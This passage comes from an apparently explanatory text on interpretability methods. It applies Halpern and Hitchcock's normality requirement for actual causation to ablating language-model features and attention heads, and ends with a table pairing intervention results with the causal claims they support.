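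Another option is to accept only some witnesses. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, require the situation described by the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. Under this requirement, the antidote no longer counts as a cause, because a situation in which the assassin adds poison without his only reason for doing so is less normal than what actually happened.

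The normality requirement also helps in choosing what to freeze. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the two tracks rejoin before the station. If we hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track, it would not have arrived unless the engineer had flipped the switch, so flipping it counts as a cause of the arrival. Normality rules this out, since a train normally goes where the switch sends it. An analyst could make the same mistake with a feature that only directs a head to one of two words with the same content. If the analyst freezes only the weight on the second word, removing the feature leaves the head with almost no attention to either word, and the output collapses. Freezing the whole pattern avoids this because the weights still sum to one.

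Normality can't settle everything, however. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically obey their equations, and a frozen pattern breaks the equation for attention. Applied strictly, this assumption counts against the good verdicts as well as the bad ones. But most features are inactive on most tokens, so a state without the feature is in one respect more typical. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that someone has to weigh these considerations. They argue that the equations of a causal model are objective, but that judgments of actual causation partly depend on norms one has to defend.

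For a language model, a reasonable norm is closeness to its behavior on real text. An analyst can look for other prompts on which the head shows a similar pattern without the feature. If a text states a fact twice, the analyst can also delete the second statement and remove the feature again. This doesn't count as a witness under the definition, because it changes the prompt, but it leaves the head no second statement to switch to and needs no frozen pattern. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

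The replacement value needs the same care. The definition accepts any alternative $x'$, so a flip produced by setting a feature to −5 times its activation technically satisfies it. A flip produced by setting the feature to zero, or to a value from a real prompt, is more convincing.

### Wordings for a report

A causal claim should name the outcome, the value that replaced the component's own, and what the analyst held fixed. The examples below omit the replacement value, which is always zero.

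| Result | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A nonzero DLA share, no intervention | "With the final scale held at its value on this prompt, the head accounts for 0.5 of the 3.3 by which 'Mary' leads 'John'." |
| Zero credit in a graph, no other test | "The graph gives this feature no credit. It would not show an effect through attention patterns or scales." |
| The answer changes only in the local replacement model | "In the replacement model for this prompt, the answer depends on this feature." |
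| The answer changes in the original model with patterns and scales frozen | "The feature is an actual cause of the answer, given the attention patterns and scales on this prompt." |
| The answer changes with everything free | "Without the feature, the model would have given a different answer." |
| The answer changes when frozen but not when free, and a backup took over | "The feature produced the answer here. Without it, the model would have taken the same answer from the second statement of the fact." |
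| The answer changes when frozen but not when free, because later heads had been erasing the head's output | "The head favoured the answer, but later heads cancelled most of its contribution, and the answer did not depend on it." |
| The answer changes only when attention patterns are free | "The feature caused the answer by changing where heads attended." |
| The answer changes only when two features are removed together | "The two features together caused the answer. Either one would have been enough." |
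| A large share, but the answer never changes | "The head contributed to the token's lead. No removal we tried changed the answer." |
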